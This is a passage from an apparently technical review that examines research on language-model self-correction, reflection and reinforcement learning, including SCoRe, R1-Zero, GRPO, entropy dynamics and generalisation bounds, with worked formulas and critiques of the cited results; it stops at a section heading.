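*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its answer with no outside information about whether it is right. Some earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but their programs compared each answer with the known solution and stopped revising once it was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The rule prevents a score from falling, and even random guesses among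 the remaining options would raise it. Without the rule, GPT-3.5's score fell to 38.1% after one round of revision. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, its score fell from 75.9% to 75.1%, and Llama-2-70b's fell from 62.0% to 43.5%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Poor judgement alone would not lower accuracy, though. Suppose a model keeps its right answers with probability $a$ and its wrong ones with probability $b$, and otherwise answers again from scratch. If its success rate on the problem is $p$, revision changes its accuracy by

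$$p(1-p)(a-b).$$

A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has $a=b$, so its accuracy stays the same. A large loss requires another cause, such as a second attempt that is worse than the first. The paper suggests that the request to review can cause this by biasing the model away from the answer it would have given to the question alone. The wording of the request mattered. Llama-2 scored 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0% on GSM8K after three versions of the request, all below its first attempt.

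A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look more effective than it is. On a constrained writing task, a published method raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 by having the model revise its answer. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revising, and revision lowered this to 75.1.

The paper's title no longer holds for every model. The table of open-weight models in the previous section showed that prompting alone now helps some models on some tasks.

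### Learning from examples of corrections

An obvious remedy is to train the model on good corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) before developing their own method, SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from the MATH dataset, then asked it to correct any errors. One supervised method, STaR, trained only on the transcripts in which a wrong answer became a right one. Another trained on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right.

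| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 500 test problems, not of the wrong or right answers.

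Training with STaR made the model change more right answers to wrong ones, which is unsurprising because none of its training examples began with a right answer. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were right fixed this problem, but also made the model less likely to correct wrong answers. The model trained on paired answers stopped correcting altogether. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse, in which the model gives its best first answer and then changes it little or not at all.

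Testing the paired-answer model on two sets of first answers revealed a second problem. As training went on, the model got better at correcting answers from the original model, even for new problems, but worse at correcting its own. Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so a fixed set of corrections gradually stops matching them.

### SCoRe

On-policy reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model always trains on its current mistakes, but it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the model soon stopped changing its first answer. On the training problems, repeating a correct first answer earns as much reward as correcting a wrong one.

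SCoRe trains in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer and applies a strong KL penalty to the first. For mathematics, this penalty has a coefficient of $\beta=0.1$, ten times that of the ordinary penalty used throughout training. The strong penalty keeps the first answers close to the base model's, including their mistakes, so that the model still has errors to correct.

This penalty has a different role from the one in the formula for the optimum, which limits how far the policy moves to increase reward. Kumar and colleagues credit each attempt only with its own reward, and in this stage the first attempt has none. When the reward is constant, the tilted distribution equals the reference model for any value of $\beta$, so ideal training would leave first answers unchanged. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on other prompts can change first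 answers unless the penalty holds them in place.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to ten times the change in correctness. The second answer's reward is then 11 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong and −10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. As with Tan and Hong's reward for improvement, the first answer's quality cancels, so the optimum is the same as for an 11-fold reward for the second answer. At the ordinary $\beta$ of 0.01, the plain reward already multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{100}$, so according to the formula the bonus should barely change the optimum. Yet without the bonus the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.6, so its benefit must come from how training proceeds rather than from a different optimum.

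Removing the first stage cut the gain to 2.2 points, as did replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage. These differences are modest, since one point is five test problems. A model trained only on first answers scored 61.8%, then 59.4% after revision. It never practised revising, yet it lost only 2.4 points, compared with the base model's 11.2. More than half of SCoRe's improvement in revision could therefore come from generalisation.

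Going from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4 is an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. However, SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to fix, and the share fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

The results on code were different. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on a set of short Python problems, then tested it on HumanEval. The gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mostly because the model fixed its programs on 15.2% of problems instead of 7.9%. Its first answers got slightly worse. A model trained with the paired-answer method was nearly as good at repairing another model's programs, at 59.8% against 60.6% for SCoRe, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that practice on the model's own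 mistakes matters.

Revision uses extra responses, so it should also be compared with voting over the same number of independent answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Revision did better with SCoRe. With 32 responses per problem, voting over independent answers added 7.4 points, and voting over 16 answers that had each been revised once added 10.5. Further rounds of revision helped little. Over ten attempts, accuracy on MATH levelled off soon after the second. Under the two-state formula from the previous section, it would have approached 86% if the rates of fixing and spoiling answers had stayed constant.

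### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In SCoRe, the model gives its second answer in a separate turn, but reasoning models often reconsider within a single response. For a time, reinforcement learning seemed to have created this behaviour. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the developers reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written.

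Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and in several others. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 MATH questions and searched for reflection using a list of phrases and a language-model judge. Nearly all the base models showed some reflection. One response from DeepSeek-V3-Base includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent but did not introduce it.

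Responses that included reflection were not reliably more accurate. For questions that had prompted reflection, the team sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero and compared those with and without it. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. A model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly, so this doesn't prove that reflection is useless.

Longer responses are weak evidence too. R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters, compared with 1,039 for the base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues trace some of this kind of growth to GRPO, which divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. A wrong response of 2,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 200 tokens, so training discourages long wrong responses less. This effect comes from the optimiser and would occur even if reflection never helped.

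### Starting habits

If the base model supplies the habit of reflecting, models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

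Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches more than Llama did. To test whether this explained Qwen's better performance, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen, and did equally well when every example solution reached a wrong answer. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30–35%. The habits therefore mattered more than the examples' correctness or extra length.

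When the examples also included setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced those two habits. In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these habits. After reinforcement learning, this model matched Qwen, while a version trained on text with few such habits improved little. This is strong causal evidence, though it comes from one small model and one game.

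### Does reflection change the answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the effect of reflection in eight open-weight reasoning models. They collected 3,427 responses per model on five mathematics benchmarks and used another language model to find each point where a response reached a candidate answer. More than 90% of the reflections that followed confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

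The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because these models usually get the first answer right and most reflections have nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means it made about a quarter more errors.

Training on reflection mostly improved the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. In another experiment, they varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0 to 100%. The chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed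 around 4–6%, so, as with STaR, examples of correction did not teach the model to correct.

After reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller of two models and 4.6 points in the larger, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

All these counts begin after the first complete answer, so they leave out any error the model corrects partway through a calculation. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats this kind of correction as a separate category, "reflection on intermediate parts", and excludes remarks that only express confidence or doubt. Some of the improvement in first answers could come from this earlier self-correction.

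### Checking and sharpening

One theory is that a model can improve its own answer without new information because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Mind the Gap* with the generation–verification gap, the accuracy a model gains when it filters or reweights its responses by its own judgement of them. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are right, and it approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Among the approved responses, 64% are right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model approved right and wrong responses at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

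The team sampled 128 responses per problem from a range of base models. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap. With a suitable method of checking, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute. On factual questions, models of every size had almost no gap, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku, reweighting raised Qwen-2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, but smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, so checking seems to be a skill that models must first learn.

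The other theory, called sharpening, locates the hidden knowledge in the probabilities of the responses themselves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the fact that a model can easily compute the probability of a finished response but may struggle to find the most probable one. Choosing the likeliest token at each step need not lead there. In the simplest version of their theory, the reward is the log-probability of the response under the base model. Putting this into the tilted formula gives

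$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With three possible responses at 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum cubes these probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 17% and 5%. This helps if the most likely response is right, but otherwise it makes a wrong response more likely.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested the idea by sampling up to 50 responses and keeping the most probable one. For every model they tried, this beat choosing the most likely token at each step on at least one task. Correct responses also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. The method sometimes failed. For example, GPT-3.5's most probable responses to GSM8K problems were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Training can build the improvement into the model. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its own most probable responses raised its accuracy on MATH by 19% in relative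 terms, though this figure comes from the best checkpoint of each run.

The number of samples that sharpening needs also depends on coverage. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number any such method needs grows in proportion to the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*)$ over prompts, where $y^*$ is the most probable response. If that response typically has a probability of one in a thousand, the method needs on the order of thousands of samples. Deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement for some families of models.

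The two theories overlap, since Huang, Block and colleagues let a model's explicit judgement serve as the reward, but they differ over where the useful information lies. The near-zero gap on facts and the failures on sudoku fit the checking theory well, and poor checking would explain why early models gained nothing from revising. Sharpening fits the finding that training mostly improves first answers. Neither theory fully explains SCoRe, because its verifier has access to the right answers and so supplies information the model may lack.

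### What the formula predicts

The tilted formula explains Kang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison better than one might expect. Tilting the distribution over whole responses also tilts the distribution over continuations of any partial response in the same way. After a wrong first answer, the odds of finishing with the right one therefore rise by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, as the odds of solving the problem overall. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and reflection corrects 5% of the wrong ones and never changes a right one to a wrong one. The table shows the effect of multiplying the odds by 1.5.

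| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 60.0% | 68.7% |
| Wrong first answers rescued | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Final answer right | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| Points added by reflection | 2.0 | 2.3 |

After training, reflection corrects a much larger share of wrong answers, but it adds only 0.3 points more than before because fewer wrong answers remain. Kang and colleagues infer from a similar split of the gains between first attempts and reflection that reinforcement learning improves first attempts rather than reflection. The split can't establish that, because it doesn't compare how often reflection corrects wrong answers before and after training. The predicted pattern comes from rewarding only the final answer and depends little on the KL penalty, which sets the size of the change.

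If the model makes its second attempt separately from the first, the formula predicts that training raises the odds of a right answer to any one problem by the same factor whether the first answer was right or wrong. The model should therefore fix more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones, and with SCoRe it did both. On code, the odds of fixing a wrong answer rose by a factor of 2.3 and the odds of keeping a right one by a factor of 1.7, which are fairly close. In mathematics, the factors were 1.6 and 18. Averaging over problems of different difficulty could produce some of this difference, since wrong answers cluster on problems the model can hardly solve. But an imbalance this large suggests that training mainly taught the model to stop treating the request for a correction as evidence of a mistake.

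The formula takes the reference model as given, so it does not predict whether base models reflect. But the covariance argument that applied to sycophancy implies that training will make a habit more common if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Gandhi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they did not measure the association between habits and correctness before training.

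The difference between Qwen and Llama is harder to explain this way. Gandhi and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, at which the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1000}$. At the optimum, both models would therefore solve virtually every training puzzle, even those they had initially solved one time in a million. Fine-tuning Llama on better habits could hardly have raised that optimum, so it must have changed how close the model could get to it in 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle.

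## Why does accuracy on reasoning problems rise during training?

The tilted formula describes the policy at the end of training, but a real run makes thousands of small updates and may never reach that policy. Tan and Hong also derive how the policy changes during training with an idealised optimiser. Accuracy on a single problem then follows an S-shaped curve that depends only on the reference success rate, $\beta$ and the training time.

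### The path to the optimum

Ordinary gradient ascent takes the step that raises the objective fastest for a given change in the network's parameters. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of the step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, so the result doesn't depend on how the network encodes its probabilities. Natural gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps. If every response has its own freely adjustable probability, the flow is

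$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the same for every response and keeps the probabilities summing to one. The reward pushes a response's probability up, and the penalty pulls it back in proportion to how far it has already moved.

Let $\lambda$ be the value of $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a correct response minus its value for an incorrect one. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $c_t$ and leaves

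$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=1-\beta\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda_t=\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}.$$

For two correct responses the rewards cancel as well, so their difference starts at zero and stays there. The policy therefore stays in the family of tilted distributions. At time $t$, $\lambda_t$ replaces $1/\beta$ in the formula for the optimum, so training has added $\lambda_t$ to the log-odds of success. The table shows the resulting accuracies at $\beta=0.25$, and the last column shows accuracies for training without a penalty.

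| Reference success rate | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 8 | Limit | No penalty, t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Accuracy $R$ rises at the rate $R(1-R)\,e^{-\beta t}$. Problems that the model solves half the time improve fastest, while very hard ones barely improve at first because there are few successes to reinforce. Without the penalty, $\lambda_t = t$, and the odds of success grow indefinitely by a factor of $e$ per unit of time. A problem that the model initially solves one time in a thousand would then pass 50% at about $t=6.9$. The reward therefore causes the rise, while the penalty slows it and limits the accuracy the model can reach.

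At every time $t$ in training, the policy is the exact optimum for a larger penalty, $\beta/(1-e^{-\beta t})$, which is 0.64 at $t=2$ in the example. Stopping early therefore gives the same policy as training to the end with a larger $\beta$, which may be why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping.

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* that each exact natural gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by $1-\eta\beta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.25$, halving the distance takes 27 steps. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001, the value Gandhi and colleagues used, raises this to about 6,900. After a few hundred steps with such a weak penalty, a run is still near the start of the path, so the formula for the optimum predicts little about it.

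An exact step requires the reward of every possible response, but a real run only has samples. Wang and colleagues study an estimate that divides the reward of each sampled response by its probability. Suppose a problem has one correct response, with a probability of 0.001, and each update uses eight samples. About 99.2% of updates miss that response. When it appears once, its reward is estimated as 125 instead of 1. The estimate is right on average, but a single run can look very different from the smooth path of exact training. Momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones, provably speeds up exact training within a safe range, though sampling noise can hide the benefit. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, increasing the momentum coefficient raised mean validation accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points. The tilted formula contains no momentum term, so this gain came from the optimiser.

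### The distance still to go

As an earlier section noted, the coin formula gives the distance from any tilted policy to the optimum, and the proof is short. Let $R$ be the policy's current accuracy and $R^*$ the optimum's. Both distributions are tilts of the same reference model, so $\pi_t(y)/\pi^*(y)$ equals $R/R^*$ for every correct response and $(1-R)/(1-R^*)$ for every incorrect one. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's responses gives

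$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*)=R\log\frac{R}{R^*}+(1-R)\log\frac{1-R}{1-R^*}.$$

Tan and Hong's theorem gives the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that measures the shortfall. The direction matters most when the penalty is weak. For an untrained model with a success rate of 0.1 and $\beta=0.01$, the true shortfall is 0.88, while the opposite direction would give 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the true shortfall approaches $1-R$, the share of answers that are still wrong, whereas the value from the opposite direction approaches zero, which would wrongly imply that the model had nothing left to learn.

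### GRPO's version of the path

GRPO optimises rewards standardised within each group of responses, rather than the plain 0/1 reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) puts the standardised reward into the tilted formula. The standardised rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. This difference is 2 when the model is right half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 0.1 and about 32 at 0.001. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes much more strongly than the plain reward does.

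Mroueh assumes that each round of training reaches the optimum for the rewards standardised at the previous round's success rate, with the original reference model in the penalty. The success rate then follows

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is always positive, so after any round the success rate is above the reference rate. Any fixed point, meaning a rate that another round would leave unchanged, must also lie above it. Mroueh calls this result success amplification.

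Even with amplification, the success rate can fall from one round to the next. With a reference rate of 0.1 and $\beta=2$, it goes from 0.10 to 0.37, back to 0.24, and then settles near 0.26, compared with 0.15 under the plain reward at the same $\beta$. With a reference rate of 0.001 and $\beta=5$, it jumps to 0.35, drops to 0.0015, climbs to 0.14 and keeps swinging. These swings come from the assumption that each round reaches its optimum. The update gives successes an enormous boost when they are rare, and the boost disappears once they are common. If the same rule operated in very small steps, the rate in the second example would climb steadily and settle at a fixed point of about 0.009.

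To test the theory, Mroueh trained a small Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with $\beta=0.1$ and sampled 50 answers to each of 1,319 test questions. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. On some questions it climbed quickly to 1, and on others it oscillated. Questions that began with no successes barely improved. Mroueh takes this as support for the theory, because under the recursion a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. But 50 samples are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one in a thousand, since a question with the latter rate would show no successes 95% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the recursion multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so it predicts almost perfect accuracy even on a question that starts at one in a thousand.

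The trained model was far from that. Mroueh found that the average distance between the success rates and their predicted fixed points shrank and then levelled off, and attributed the remaining distance to computational and statistical error. The analysis also leaves out GRPO's clipping. More fundamentally, the recursion does not apply to these test questions, because the model received no reward on them during training.

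### Entropy and accuracy

As accuracy rises, a model's choices usually become more predictable. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this with token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token in nats. An entropy of zero means that the model always makes the same choice. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, and compared entropy $H$ on the training prompts with accuracy $R$ on separate validation problems. Within each run the two followed

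$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about 1 percentage point. Three different algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. If the relation holds to the end, accuracy can't pass $b-a$, its value when entropy runs out.

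The gradient-flow path has its own relation between entropy and accuracy. Let $H_1$ be the entropy of the reference model's correct responses, taken as a distribution of their own, and $H_0$ the entropy of its incorrect ones. Tilting leaves both unchanged, so the entropy over whole responses is

$$H=h(R)+R\,H_1+(1-R)\,H_0,$$

where $h(R)$ is the entropy of a coin flip with probability $R$. This is not an exponential curve, and it need not fall as accuracy rises. Suppose training takes accuracy from 0.10 to 0.86. If correct and incorrect responses are equally varied, with 2 nats each, entropy starts at 2.33, peaks at 2.69 and ends at 2.41. If the correct ones have 1 nat and the incorrect ones 3, it falls from 3.13 to 1.69. A trade-off between entropy and accuracy therefore depends on the reference model having more ways to be wrong than to be right. Even at perfect accuracy, the entropy on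 this path is $H_1$, which is above zero whenever the reference model has more than one correct response. In Cui and colleagues' runs it fell to nearly zero, so those models must have left the path.

Tan and Hong nevertheless present the exponential curve as a consequence of their theory. Their derivation sets the average target accuracy to 1, which is impossible at any positive $\beta$ unless the reference model is already always right. Under that assumption, the exponential of their divergence is exactly $1/R$, where $R$ is the accuracy, but they replace it with the straight line $2-R$. This approximation is close near the end of training, where it gives 1.10 instead of 1.11 at an accuracy of 0.9, but at an accuracy of 0.1 it gives 1.9 instead of 10.

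The part of the derivation that introduces entropy has a worse problem. It uses a formula for the change in entropy over one update and sets the learning rate at step $n$ to $e^{-\beta n}/\beta$, which is exactly the tilt still missing, $1/\beta-\lambda_n$. A natural gradient step of that size on the reward reaches the optimum at once, whatever the accuracy was before. The entropy after the step is therefore constant, so it can't change as accuracy rises. Cui and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to zero in these runs, so the finite optimum that the derivation relies on did not exist.

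The borrowed formula is more useful by itself. For a natural gradient step of size $\eta$, Cui and colleagues give the change in entropy as approximately

$$-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Entropy falls when the responses that are already likely are also the ones that do better than average, and rises when the successes are unlikely ones. For ordinary policy gradients the advantage carries an extra factor of $\pi(y)$. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, this covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to the right answer. The estimate has limits, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping interacts with entropy in ways that contradict it.

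The exponential curve relating entropy to accuracy can also shift when the training method changes. When Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was also higher, at 40.6% instead of 38.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 52.2% instead of 45.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), which used the clipping thresholds to raise or lower entropy, accuracy suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it exploded. The curve seems to describe runs without such interventions, so it is useful for forecasting but is weak evidence about why accuracy rises.

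### Why responses get longer

Reasoning models often write longer responses as training goes on. This may be because longer solutions are more often right, in which case a reward for being right also favours length, by the covariance argument in the section on instruction following. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues worked this out for a task simple enough to analyse completely.

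The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. Most training examples state only the answer, but a fraction $p$ work through the list one multiplication at a time. A network learns the step-by-step method easily, but learning to get the answer in a single step is extremely hard when the list is long. After pretraining, the network therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a short answer that is a guess, right half the time.

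Now keep only the correct responses and train on those. Long solutions make up a share

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

of what remains, which means that their odds have doubled. If the model keeps guessing on short answers, the odds double again in the next round. Starting from 5%, the share of long solutions goes to 10%, 17%, 30% and 46%. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, the change in behaviour is sudden. A long solution begins by copying the first number, and half of the short guesses happen to match it. The model then continues with weight $p$ or stops with weight $(1-p)/2$, so it switches from guessing to working through the list when $p$ passes one third.

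Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model and saw the same pattern in transformers. When the inputs were lists of 50 numbers and 25% of examples had long solutions, greedy accuracy was still at chance after pretraining on about ten million sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% after comparatively few samples, while responses grew from 1 token to 50. When reinforcement learning began after too little pretraining, responses could get longer without the model learning the task.

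The tilted formula explains only the first doubling. For a single problem, training on correct responses leads to the filtered model, in which every short answer is right. Long solutions would rise from 5% of responses to 10% and stop there, because a correct guess earns as much reward as a correct calculation. The doubling continues only because the network can't learn the right short answer for each list, so its short answers go back to being guesses. The growth in length therefore comes from both the reward and a limit on what the network can learn, and the argument doesn't require a KL penalty.

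Experiments on harder tasks support part of this account. Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to multiply whole numbers, with written working in only some of the examples. Reinforcement learning usually raised accuracy and response length quickly. It failed for seven-digit numbers with working in 10% of examples, where the model had not learned the long method during pretraining. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly made this model as accurate as one fine-tuned on full reasoning. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the later responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on its original pretraining by then, but the doubling argument doesn't cover this phase.

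Length can also grow for worse reasons, such as GRPO penalising each token less in long wrong answers, as the previous section described. If short solutions are more often right, responses should get shorter by the same argument.

### Problems outside the training set

The formulas for the path apply only to problems that the model trains on. Tan and Hong state explicitly that under natural gradient flow, the policy on each prompt evolves independently, at a rate that doesn't depend on how common the prompt is in the data. A prompt that never appears in training contributes nothing to the objective. If the policy were a table of probabilities, the entries for that prompt would stay at their reference values, and test accuracy would never change.

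Researchers usually report test accuracy, but the theory predicts no improvement on questions unseen in training. In Mroueh's experiment, accuracy on such questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. A gain on new problems has to come from parameters that different prompts share, and the theory's omission of this sharing is the largest gap in its account of reasoning.

Multiplying 1s and −1s shows how training on some problems can help with others. There are about $10^{15}$ lists of 50 numbers, so nearly every test list is new to the model. Once the model has learned the long method, reinforcement learning mainly has to make it more likely to keep writing instead of guessing. That choice is the same for every list, so success on one list makes the right choice more likely on all of them. Something similar might happen when a language model learns to check its results or set out its working, but real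 problems differ from each other much more than these lists do.

Entropy measurements suggest that updates also change the model's responses to other prompts, though to a lesser extent. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts within the training domain than on prompts outside it.

Statistical learning theory can put a guarantee on transfer without explaining it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the idea that an update which takes few bits to describe has little room to memorise particular problems. Suppose that $C$ bits describe the change to the model's parameters, and that training used $m$ prompts drawn at random from some population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, accuracy on new prompts from that population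 is no lower than accuracy on the training prompts minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses sampled per prompt to measure the training accuracy. With 10,000 prompts, 16 responses each and $\delta=0.05$, a 100-bit update loses at most 8 percentage points. For a million-bit update the formula subtracts more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

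Ordinary fine-tuning changes too many parameters to give a useful guarantee of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a normal model by reinforcement learning, then taught a second model to imitate it using an update with as little as one adjustable number, and rounded the result. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the original's performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the base model and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

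Such a small update can hold most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that training mostly adjusts a few general tendencies rather than storing a separate improvement for each problem. The bound doesn't depend on how the update was produced, and it includes neither the KL penalty nor the tilted distribution. It applies only to the compressed models, not the ones they imitate, and only to new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

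Transfer between tasks is uneven. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. If the gains came from raising the odds of success on particular mathematics problems, chat prompts should have helped little.

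Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended responses, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier had a length-adjusted win rate of 29.9%, compared with 61.2% for the model trained on chat prompts with a reward model. Using a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from the web gave only 30.3%. Keeping the mathematics prompts but replacing the verifier with a reward model gave only 34.3%, so most of the difference came from training on open-ended requests.

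## Can training reach solutions that the reference model almost never produces?

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces during training. Some researchers conclude that it does little more than make models more reliable on problems they could already solve with enough tries. Others have trained models to solve problems that the starting model failed more than a thousand times in a row. The tilted formula is compatible with both results. With the weak KL penalties common in reasoning runs, it allows the probability of a rare solution to grow almost without limit, so the practical obstacle is finding that solution.

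### The growth bound

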